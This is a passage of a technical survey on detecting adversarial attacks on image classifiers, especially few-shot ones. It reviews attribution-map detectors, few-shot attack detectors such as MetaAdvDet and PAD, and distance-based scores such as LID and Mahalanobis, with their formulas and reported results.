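| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.967 | 33% / 70% | 0.999 | 94% / 99% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.958 | 7% / 66% | 0.971 | 21% / 75% |

ML-LOO's results were strong for 2019, with a higher AUROC than the three rival detectors in every row. But even with an AUROC of 0.958, it caught only 7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

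In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on Carlini-Wagner attacks with randomly chosen margins $\kappa$ between 1 and 29. On new attacks of the same kind, the detector had an AUROC of 0.840 and caught 42% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. At the same false positive rate, it caught 21% of attacks with no margin (AUROC 0.711) and 94% of attacks with a margin of 50 (AUROC 0.988).

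The attack with no margin appears to be the same one as in the table, since one of the other detectors has identical scores in both experiments. If so, ML-LOO's AUROC on this attack fell from 0.995 to 0.711 only because it had trained on stronger versions. The other detectors did even worse on the mixed attacks, with AUROCs of at most 0.65. ML-LOO evidently relies more on the features of the particular attack it trained on than on features that attacks share.

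### A classifier trained on SHAP values

Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, gave the whole map to a second classifier. They computed approximate SHAP values for ImageNet photographs with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $b$ to the actual image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} g_i(z_s), \qquad z_s = b + \tfrac{s}{m}(x - b)$$

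Here $g_i(z_s)$ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to feature $i$ at $z_s$, one of $m$ evenly spaced points on the path.

They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the maps of clean photographs from those of attacked ones. They had 10,000 pairs and held out a fifth for testing. The forest classified 99.81% to 99.87% of the images correctly, depending on the attack, and plain logistic regression classified about 99% correctly.

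Low confidence does not seem to fully explain the smaller SHAP values of attacked images. In one of Saito and Wang's examples, the network classified an image as an African elephant with 99.00% confidence and, after the attack, as a ping-pong ball with 99.21% confidence, yet the attacked image had smaller SHAP values. They saw the same difference in the distributions for 1,000 test images and took this to mean that the network lacks evidence for its wrong answers.

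However, all three of their attacks were versions of the basic iterative method, and the forest was tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on. The test set also had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, while only one image in 1,000 is adversarial in the service described earlier. In that service, an error rate of 0.2% on both clean and attacked images would still produce about 200 false alarms for every 100 real attacks.

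### Two later tests

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-examined AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a 2018 method for detecting adversarial inputs to face recognition models. AmI uses the idea of attribution without producing a map. It finds the neurons that respond to features people can name, such as eyes or noses, strengthens them, weakens the others and runs the photograph again. If the predicted person changes, AmI flags the photograph, on the grounds that the first prediction didn't depend on recognisable features.

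The original paper reported detection rates of 85% to 98% on six attacks. Ma and Ye used the same code and data with the default settings and got between 19% and 66%. They matched the published figures only by choosing a separate value of $\beta$, a parameter that controls how much AmI strengthens the neurons, for each attack. The default was 60, and the values that worked ranged from 8 to 19. An operator could not choose $\beta$ this way because they don't know which attack is coming.

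The original test set contained only attacked images, so it could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI on 6,705 images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. With $\beta$ at 5, it flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the face recogniser and 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the recogniser still labelled correctly. Ma and Ye count the correctly labelled images as harmless, although these had also been through the attack. AmI's results also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

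The other test concerns NoiseCAM, which compares two relatives of Grad-CAM. One gives each feature map a single weight $w_k$, and the other weights each position by its own gradient $g^k_{ij}$. NoiseCAM subtracts the second weight from the first:

$$M^{\text{noise}}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k - \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The reasoning is that the single weight reflects both the real evidence for the class and the effect of the perturbation, while the local weights mostly reflect the real evidence. Subtracting the local weights from the single weight should therefore leave the effect of the perturbation.

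*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tested NoiseCAM on 43 classes of German traffic signs, using a small convolutional network that labelled 90.3% of clean signs correctly. The threshold was the median score of images with random noise about as strong as the attack. The AUROC was 0.392 in a first test, which is worse than chance. It was 0.52 to 0.53 against FGSM at four strengths.

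The detailed results show that the detector classified about 53% of all images correctly, counting both attacked and harmless ones, though the abstract describes this figure as the share of adversarial inputs identified. The detector caught 45.2% of the weakest attacks and 32.3% of the strongest. The reported precision and accuracy fit a test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless images. If the set was balanced this way, the detector also flagged about 42% of the harmless images when tested with the weakest attacks and 26% with the strongest.

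A much simpler detector that used only the classifier's confidence reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83. It caught over 90% of the attacks but apparently also flagged more than half of the harmless images. So on these signs, the attribution maps contained less usable information than the confidence score the classifier had already computed.

### Why the results differ so much

The type of map probably matters more to the traffic-sign study's weak result than the low resolution of its images, which the study gives as a partial explanation. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, but so were the CIFAR-10 photographs on which ML-LOO did so well. FGSM is not unusually hard to detect either, since ML-LOO reached an AUROC of 0.997 against it with the ResNet. Leave-one-out scores each pixel separately, while the inner layers of a small convolutional network have only a coarse grid. In the sign images the study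 shows, the attacked maps still covered the sign and were only a little fainter and more diffuse.

The detectors' decision rules also came from different data. ML-LOO and the random forest were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the attack they were meant to detect. NoiseCAM used no attacked examples, only a threshold set at the median score of a set of noisy images, so it would flag about half of any similar noisy images.

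The harmless images were clean in the main tests of ML-LOO and the random forest, but NoiseCAM also had to distinguish attacked images from images with random noise. This is harder and closer to real use, where harmless photographs may be grainy or badly compressed. A detector trained only on clean and attacked images could learn to flag any disturbance.

Thresholds on the spread of a map are also hard to carry over to new data. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, tested such thresholds against PGD. On CIFAR-10, the better of their two measures caught 93.5% of attacks, and 99.6% of the images it flagged were attacks. However, their rule for the median absolute deviation flagged large spreads on MNIST but small ones on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, the method behind Saito and Wang's maps, they found no significant difference in spread between clean and attacked images.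 They judge the approach unsuitable for ImageNet-like images and for attacks of mixed confidence. These results need not contradict Saito and Wang, whose forest could use the whole map instead of one summary number.

### In a few-shot task, the map depends on the support set

None of these experiments used a few-shot classifier, where the same photograph can have a different map in every episode. A prototypical network makes it easy to see why. Suppose that covering patch $i$ changes the query's embedding by $\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{(i)})$. With squared distances as logits, the gap between the logits of classes $a$ and $b$ then falls by exactly

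$$2\,\Delta_i \cdot (c_a - c_b)$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the prototypes. The change $\Delta_i$ depends only on the photograph and the network, but the difference between the prototypes depends on the support set. In this invented example, the embedding has two dimensions and the query is a clean lynx:

| Part covered | $\Delta_i$ | Rival is wildcat, $c_a - c_b = (3, 1)$ | Rival is badger, $c_a - c_b = (1, 4)$ |
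|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | (2, 0) | 12 | 4 |
| Coat | (0, 2) | 4 | 16 |

The ears matter most for telling a lynx from a wildcat, while the coat matters most for telling it from a badger. New support images of the same animals would also change the map by shifting the prototypes, though usually by less. The spread varies too, because lynxes are harder to tell from wildcats than from badgers, and the probabilities are more sensitive when the classifier is less confident. A threshold set on easy episodes could therefore flag many clean queries in a hard one.

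As with other few-shot detectors, the clean reference statistics must come from other classes. An operator could build several thousand clean episodes of the same size from the training classes, compute the spread for each query and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. To check the threshold, the operator could treat each support image of the real task in turn as a held-out query. A 5-way 5-shot task would give 25 maps, which might be enough to reveal a badly wrong threshold. This check assumes that the support set is clean.

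At the highest attack strength, NoiseCAM's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for the three traffic signs with the best results, and around 0.35 or below for the three with the worst, which included "road work" and "keep left". If detection varies this much among classes the network was trained on, good results on some classes are weak evidence of good results on others.

ML-LOO's inner-layer scores may be easier to use. In a prototypical network or Tip-Adapter, the image encoder stays the same in every task, so an inner neuron's scores for a given photograph do not depend on the support set. The logistic regression could be trained on attacks against the training classes and then used on new classes. This would not work as well with MAML or LoRA on the image encoder, because they change the encoder's weights for each task.

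The amount of computation is another obstacle. ML-LOO masks each colour value separately, which takes 3,072 extra passes through the classifier for a CIFAR image and would take 21,168 for a miniImageNet image. One common version of CLIP cuts its input into 49 square patches, so masking a whole patch at a time would take only 49 extra passes. It is an open question how well a spread computed from only 49 scores separates attacks from clean images.

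There is some direct evidence that attacks disturb the maps of few-shot CLIP models. Feng and colleagues studied CLIP with prompts tuned on a few labelled images. Their map scores image patch $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}$$

where $v_{ic}$ is what the patch contributes to channel $c$ of CLIP's summary of the image, $\lambda_i$ is how closely the patch matches what that summary looks for, and $w_c$ is how strongly the class score depends on the channel. They also computed a map over the words of the class text. When they attacked only the image with PGD, both maps shifted, although the text had not changed.

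They illustrate this with an example but did not build a detector, so they report no detection rate. They attribute the shift in the text map to the altered image, which changes the matching score and therefore the gradients that weight the text. If that is right, the shift in the text map partly reflects the shift in the image map, and combining the two in a detector would help less than it might seem.

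### Attackers can forge the map

The main objection to all these detectors is that an attacker can choose the explanation as well as the label. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, minimises a loss with one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term pushes the image towards a wrong label. The second can keep its Grad-CAM map close to that of the clean original, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Against an undefended ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while the maps differed from the clean ones by a mean squared error of only 0.001. A detector that looked for unusual Grad-CAM maps would have had almost nothing to find. When Noppel instead tried to change the maps as much as possible, the error was 0.339.

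The same trick can hide the visible patch that Liu and colleagues' backdoor puts on a query. Noppel poisoned about 1% of a network's training data to plant a backdoor triggered by a small white square. Grad-CAM highlighted 95% of the square's pixels at first, but only 5% after small changes to the rest of the image, and the trigger still worked every time. The attacker needed the exact model to forge the map. When Noppel prepared the images on one network and used them on another with the same backdoor, the trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time, but the maps were no longer convincing forgeries. In a few-shot task, an attacker who does not know the support set may have similar trouble forging a map that depends on it.

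One defence is to train the classifier against such attacks. In explanation-aware adversarial training, the network is trained on images that attack both the label and the map, and the loss penalises changes in either. Noppel compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which addresses only the label, and found that the ordinary kind worked about as well or better with a sixth of the computation. In one test, the attacker tried to make the map show a bright square without changing the label. This never succeeded against three ordinary methods, but it succeeded at least 99% of the time against an explanation-aware version of PGD training that had been trained on label-preserving attacks.

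Feng and colleagues apply a related idea to few-shot CLIP by tuning the prompts so that clean and attacked images have similar maps. This raised accuracy under attack from 23.4% to 25.4% on new classes and from 35.7% to 38.2% on the classes used for tuning.

Such training makes the classifier harder to fool, but it does not fix the detector, which relies on attacked images having unusual maps. If the training also keeps the maps steady under attack, the attacks that still succeed may be harder to detect.

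## Detectors trained on a few examples of each attack

Saito and Wang's random forest and ML-LOO were each trained on at least a thousand examples of the attack they were meant to detect. A defender facing a new attack may have only five examples. Some researchers therefore treat detection itself as a few-shot problem, which is easy to confuse with protecting a few-shot classifier.

*Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019) addresses the protection problem, in which the victim has few labelled images. In few-shot attack detection, the victim usually has plenty, but examples of the attack are scarce. The detector is a few-shot classifier with two classes, "clean" and "adversarial". Its support set might hold five clean images and five made with the new attack. Unaltered images of a lynx and a badger both count as "clean".

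### MetaAdvDet: learning to adapt to a new attack

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) began this line of work with *MetaAdvDet*. They attacked CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with 15 methods and built 20,000 training tasks. Each task contains clean images and images from one randomly chosen attack, so the detector trains on many small tasks that each simulate a new attack.

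The training scheme is essentially that of MAML. For each task $i$, a temporary network copies the weights $\theta$ of a master network and takes 12 gradient steps on the task's support set $S_i$, which gives it weights $\theta_i$. The master network then changes so that such copies do better on the query images $Q_i$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_i; Q_i)$$

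When a new attack appears, a copy of the master network trains for 20 steps on the few available examples. The network has only three convolutional layers. Its input is the image, so it doesn't need the victim classifier's weights or outputs.

In their main test, Ma and colleagues trained the detector on nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and then adapted it to five others. They kept similar attacks on the same side of the split. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with clean images as the positive class. They compared the detector with the same network given ordinary training on balanced data and then the same adaptation.

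| Dataset | MetaAdvDet, 1 / 5 examples | Ordinary training, 1 / 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.685 / 0.791 | 0.536 / 0.643 |
| MNIST | 0.987 / 0.993 | 0.797 / 0.808 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.848 / 0.944 | 0.744 / 0.850 |

Training on tasks clearly helped MetaAdvDet, but with one example per class on CIFAR-10, its F1 score was barely above 0.667. A detector that labels every image clean would get 0.667 on a balanced test set, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. MetaAdvDet did best on attacks that look least like added noise. With five examples, it scored 0.920 on spatial transformations, which displace parts of an image, and 0.735 on NewtonFool, which makes small changes to colour values.

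All adversarial images in a task came from a single image category, such as ships. If the clean images came from a different category, such as frogs, the task could have been easier, because the detector could improve its score by telling ships from frogs. Ma and colleagues don't make clear whether the two categories matched.

### PAD: two prototypes and a fixed split

In *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced MetaAdvDet's fine-tuning with a prototypical network. Their detector, PAD, averages the embeddings of the labelled clean images into one class centre and those of the adversarial images into another. PAD's weights stay fixed for new attacks.

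PAD also trains on 20,000 tasks built from known attacks. Its network is a ten-layer ResNet, modified to use larger filters, seven pixels wide, and no pooling in the first stage. Pooling merges neighbouring values, which can erase a faint perturbation before later layers can use it.

At test time, PAD subtracts the mean embedding from each image's embedding and scales the result to length one, separately for the support and query sets. It then labels all the queries in a task together. Let $m_{ij}$ be the squared distance from query $i$ to centre $j$, where $j$ is 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial. With $q$ queries per class, PAD looks for shares $p_{ij} \ge 0$ that minimise

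$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij} m_{ij} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_{ij} = \frac{1}{2q}, \quad \sum_i p_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is an optimal transport problem: assign the images to the two centres at the lowest total transport cost, with each centre receiving half of the total weight. The logarithmic term keeps the assignment soft, so an image can belong partly to both classes. The solution has the form $p_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-\lambda m_{ij}}\, v_j$. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds $u$ and $v$ by rescaling each row to sum to $1/2q$, then each column to sum to $1/2$. Rescaling the rows changes the column sums, and vice versa, so the algorithm repeats both steps until both conditions hold.

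With only two classes, this reduces to one threshold $t$ for the whole batch. The fraction of image $i$ assigned to "adversarial" is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\lambda(m_{i0} - m_{i1} - t)\big)}$$

and $t$ takes whatever value divides the batch evenly. In this invented example with $\lambda = 1$, that value is −1.5:

| Query | Squared distance to clean centre | To adversarial centre | Nearest centre | Fraction adversarial |
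|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | clean | 0.08 |
| B | 2 | 4 | clean | 0.38 |
| C | 3 | 4 | clean | 0.62 |
| D | 4 | 3 | adversarial | 0.92 |

The even split changes the label of image C to adversarial. This is correct if C comes from a new attack whose images lie closer to the clean centre than those of the known attacks, but it is a false alarm if C is clean.

PAD then moves each centre a fifth of the way towards a weighted average of its labelled images and the queries, and repeats the whole procedure 20 times.

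The benchmark uses the same attacks as MetaAdvDet's, nine for training and five unseen during training. The ImageNet images come from Imagenette, a subset of ten easily classified classes. PACA, the other detector in the table, uses both the image and the victim classifier's confidence. The figures are the share of images each detector labels correctly, with one and with five examples of each kind.

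| Dataset | PAD | PACA | MetaAdvDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% / 99.9% | 98.4% / 99.3% | 93.1% / 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2% / 88.9% | 75.3% / 79.0% | 60.3% / 71.9% |
| ImageNet subset | 79.1% / 88.4% | 65.0% / 75.4% | 61.7% / 77.0% |

One exception to PAD's lead was AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where both rivals did better. AutoAttack partly consists of improved versions of PGD, an attack all three had trained on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rivals had overfitted to known attacks, but acknowledge that PAD is weaker on familiar kinds of attack.

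Optimal transport raised the F1 score by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points compared with choosing the nearest centre. The first stage of the network mattered far more on CIFAR-10. With small filters and pooling, and without either test-time step, PAD scored 61.8% given five examples. Larger filters and no pooling raised this to 87.4%. Much of PAD's success on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from preserving fine detail in the image.

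The even split is also a poor fit for real use, since it would flag roughly half the images in a batch with no attacks. Centring the queries on their own mean has a similar drawback, because that mean depends on how many of them are adversarial. An operator could drop both steps and judge each image separately, but this lowers F1 by 1.5 to 7.5 points on the two harder datasets. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the method assumes equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and that each task contained only one kind of attack.

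They also tested PAD against attacks designed to fool both it and the victim. PAD classified 90.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with one example and 91.5% with five. But it had first received labelled examples of these attacks, and the attacker could not respond to the updated detector. The result is therefore better evidence that PAD can recover after a known breach than that it can resist a first attempt.

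### FeatureLens: 51 measurements and a small classifier

PAD learns which traces of an attack to look for. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, choose them by hand, reducing each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe its frequencies, including how energy is divided between coarse and fine detail.
- Thirty-nine describe brightness gradients. They are the mean, spread and entropy, plus a histogram of edge directions with 36 bins.
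- Two measure the density of edges and the average response to texture filters.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean images, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

A small conventional classifier then labels the image as adversarial or not. It can be a support vector machine, a neural network with two hidden layers, or XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. These classifiers have 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, compared with around a million for a typical deep detector.

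FeatureLens is small, but it is not a few-shot method. For each attack, Yang, Liu and colleagues had 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 clean images and used 60% for training, which means 1,800 adversarial examples. When the test attack was the same as the training attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. On attacks absent from training, it ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. The tests covered FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. (The paper says that DAmageNet served only for testing, but it also lists results for detectors trained on it.)

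The lowest accuracy came from the small neural network when it was trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet, but its AUROC was still 0.992. Its scores therefore separated clean and adversarial images almost perfectly, but the threshold learned from Carlini-Wagner was wrong for DAmageNet. A few examples of a new attack might be enough to correct the threshold, and this would probably be more reliable than using them to retrain the whole detector.

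Some of the results are surprisingly good. XGBoost classified 99.7% of images correctly after training on Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which are usually faint. In another test, accuracy was only 86.8% on images with perturbations meant to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests, even though the perturbation budget was large (16/255). It would be worth checking that the clean and adversarial images in the main tests were resized and compressed in the same way, because differences would also affect frequency and gradient statistics.

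A detection method can also have good average results on unseen attacks but perform badly for some pairs of training and test attacks. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports an average AUROC above 0.98 on unseen attacks for CIFAR-10. But performance fell below 50% when a detector trained only on EAD, a relative of Carlini-Wagner, was tested on AutoAttack. The paper recommends combining detectors trained on different attacks.

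### What changes with a few-shot victim

None of these experiments used a few-shot classifier as the victim. MetaAdvDet's victims were a four-layer convolutional network and two small ResNets, and PAD's were a four-layer network and ResNet-50, all with fixed classes. FeatureLens was tested on standard attacks against conventional image classifiers. The main tests of MetaAdvDet and PAD used new attacks but the same image classes as in training. For example, a PAD detector trained on altered images of ships and frogs was tested on other altered images of ships and frogs.

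For detectors that look only at the image, a new victim network may be a smaller problem than a new type of attack. Ma and colleagues trained MetaAdvDet on CIFAR-10 attacks against a ten-layer ResNet and tested it on attacks against a four-layer network. Its F1 score was 0.918 with five examples, although it had already been trained on all the attack types. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector trained on two attacks against one network. The detector classified 97.5% of images correctly when tested on Carlini-Wagner attacks against that network, and 95% when the attacks targeted a different one.

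New classes seem harder for these detectors than new attacks, at least on simple pictures. In the closest test, MetaAdvDet was trained on handwritten digits and then tested on attacks against pictures of clothing. Its training had covered every attack type, and its few examples came from the clothing pictures. It scored 0.799 with one example and 0.870 with five. A detector trained on clothing but tested on unseen attacks scored 0.848 with one and 0.944 with five.

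FeatureLens could have the same problem because its measurements also depend on what the image shows. A photograph of a lynx in long grass has more fine detail than one of a car on an empty road, and a detector trained on cars might mistake that detail for a perturbation. The distance to clean reference images is especially vulnerable to this, since a clean photograph of a new class may lie far from reference images of old classes.

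Training on varied images probably helps a detector work on new datasets. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) found that a detector trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, worked well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they gave it a sample of clean images from the new dataset. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that a detector trained on ImageNet transferred well, but that detectors performed significantly worse when the training images were much less varied than the test images.

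A detector that uses the victim's internal features may also stop working if the few-shot method changes the image encoder, as MAML does. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved such a detector to a new classifier and tested it with attacks aimed at both the detector and the classifier. Without adaptation, its average AUROC was 0.299, well below chance. Retraining the parts that connect the detector to the classifier raised this to 0.877, while a new detector trained from scratch reached 0.840. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, scoring 0.789 against 0.764 for retraining the connecting parts. On STL-10, one of the three datasets, the corresponding scores were 0.727 and 0.564. For that dataset, 1% is about 90 photographs, more than the 25 in a 5-way 5-shot task.

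Some defences are tied even more closely to their original classes. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that adapts to each new attack from ten examples per class, but it is designed to label attacked images correctly instead of flagging them. It has a separate output for every combination of class and attack, so ten classes and nine attacks require 90 outputs. Adding a new class would require nine more outputs and examples of that class under all nine attacks.

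Detectors like PAD could use a few examples to adapt to new classes as well as new attacks. The wildlife survey's 25 labelled photographs can serve as clean examples. By using each known attack against the survey's own classifier, its operator can make an adversarial version of every photograph. This gives 25 examples per attack, five times as many as PAD had in its larger setting. Because the clean and adversarial examples show the same animals, the detector could not separate them by subject. The operator should leave each photograph out of the support set while attacking it, since a photograph that helped to define a prototype lies unusually close to it and is harder to push away.

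This procedure assumes a clean support set and supplies no examples of attacks the operator has never seen. Detectors that need no attack examples, such as two built on CLIP, avoid the second limitation. A detector like PAD might also be able to screen the support photographs, including in 1-shot tasks, where Tan and colleagues' filtering test cannot run. It would have to recognise perturbations designed to move prototypes, but its training included no such attacks.

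## Distances between image features: GeoDetect

An operator who has never seen an attack can still build a detector from clean images. The detector flags any query whose embedding lies where clean images' embeddings are rare. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, give the usual reason to expect this to work. They assume that natural images occupy a thin, curved region of the embedding space, known as the data manifold. A perturbation that makes a classifier label a lynx as a wildcat doesn't change the animal in the picture, so it should push the embedding off the manifold instead of along it.

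How easy the attack is to detect then depends on where the altered lynx ends up. If it crosses the border between the classes but stays far from the real wildcats, its distance from them reveals the attack. Distance helps little when the altered lynx ends up close to the wildcats, so Feinman and colleagues added a second measure, the network's uncertainty, which tends to be high near a border. They expected altered images that lie near the wildcats and far from any border to be the hardest to detect.

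### Four scores

Let $z$ be the query's embedding and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the embeddings of $n$ clean reference images. Let $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots$ be the distances from $z$ to the nearest of them, the second nearest and so on. The simplest score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{kNN}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) detects images from unfamiliar classes using $r_k$ alone. The method sets its threshold from clean images only and assumes nothing about how the clean data are distributed.

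Kernel density uses all the reference images but gives close ones much more weight:

$$\text{KDE}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(-\|z - z_i\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

A low density is suspicious. Feinman and colleagues take their reference images from the predicted class. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it is too small, the density has gaps between the reference images, and clean queries that fall into them look suspicious. If it is too large, the density is smoothed over the empty regions where attacks might land. More reference images allow a smaller bandwidth.

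The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them, then measure the squared distance to the closest class:

$$M(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

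The inverse matrix divides the squared deviation in each principal direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose clean embeddings have a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A deviation of 1.5 in the first direction adds 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 9.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours, and in five dimensions it takes in 32 times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the dimension from the distances:

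$$\text{LID}(z) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. In the second case, the query has no close neighbours, and all four are about equally far away. Ma, Li and colleagues expect altered images to show this second pattern because a perturbation can vary in every direction of the space, whereas similar clean images differ in only a few. In one of their illustrations, a clean point and an altered point have the same kernel density and average neighbour distance, but the clean point has an LID of about 1.5 and the altered point has one of about 4.4.

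### Results on ordinary classifiers

Lee and colleagues compared three of these scores on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They combined scores from several layers with a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images. For kernel density, they added the classifier's confidence. The table gives AUROCs first for detectors trained on the attack used in the test, then for detectors trained only on FGSM.

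| Score | Basic iterative method | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 0.823 / 0.162 | 0.559 / 0.563 |
| LID | 0.963 / 0.954 | 0.822 / 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.958 / 0.939 |

The 0.162 is far below chance, probably because the iterative attack keeps pushing an image into the wrong class until it looks more typical than a clean image. Feinman and colleagues saw the density under the wrong class rise with each step of this attack. Kernel density has also done poorly in other tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that it failed on CIFAR and that an attacker who knew about it could evade it on MNIST.

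LID's results depend heavily on the setup. Using a 12-layer network, Ma, Li and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.989 for LID against Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.822 in the table. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was ineffective against attacks built on a different network.

Later detectors apply the same ideas to other quantities. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) checks whether the training images that most influenced a prediction are also close to the query. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimensionality of gradients and reports detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10, including against the Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack attacks.

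### Twenty-five embeddings in 512 dimensions

A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labelled embeddings, each with 512 dimensions in a common version of CLIP. To estimate $\Sigma$, Lee and colleagues subtract each class's mean from its embeddings. The five differences within a class add up to zero, so the fifth follows from the other four. Each class therefore contributes at most four independent directions, for a total of at most 20. The estimated variance is zero in at least 492 directions, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

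In general, the rank is at most $K(N-1)$ for $K$ classes with $N$ images each, so it is zero in a 1-shot task. Five classes would need 104 images each to reach a rank of 512, and even then the estimates of the smallest variances would be unreliable. An operator who ignored the directions with no variance would discard 96% of all directions, probably including those where a move off the manifold would show up.

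The other scores need no inverse, but they are also less reliable with few images. If a detector averages the distances to the ten nearest support images, at least five of the ten belong to other classes. The LID estimate typically has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its value, or 22% with 20 neighbours and 45% with five. Ma, Li and colleagues used 20 or 30 neighbours from batches of 100 clean images. They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable even on samples of that size, and rely on the trained classifier to compensate.

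One remedy for the covariance is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat{\Sigma} + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})}{d}\, I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the total variance. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a shrinkage coefficient of 0.2 for much smaller matrices. With $\rho = 0.2$ and the variance spread evenly over the 20 known directions, each known direction has about 100 times the variance of an unknown one. A deviation in an unknown direction therefore counts about 100 times as much as an equal deviation in a known one. The matrix now has an inverse, but the score mostly measures how far a query departs from the 20 directions in which the support images happened to differ, and a clean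 image of a lynx in an unfamiliar pose would also depart from them.

A second remedy is to borrow the covariance from other classes and use the support images only for the class means. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they added new classes to a trained classifier. They updated the shared covariance matrix with each new class's covariance, giving it the same weight as each old class. On CIFAR-100, with half the classes new, their measure of accuracy across old and new classes was 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance. They did not test attack detection in this setting. Borrowing also assumes that lynxes vary in the same directions as the old classes.

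A class mean computed from five images is inexact, even if the borrowed covariance is exactly right. For normally distributed embeddings in 512 dimensions, a clean query's squared Mahalanobis distance to its true class mean averages 512. With a mean computed from $N$ images, the average rises to $512(1+1/N)$, which is 614 for five images and 1,024 for one. A threshold of about 566 would wrongly flag 5% of clean queries if the means were exact, but around 90% in a 5-shot task. As with ProtoShotXAI, the threshold should therefore come from tasks of the same size.

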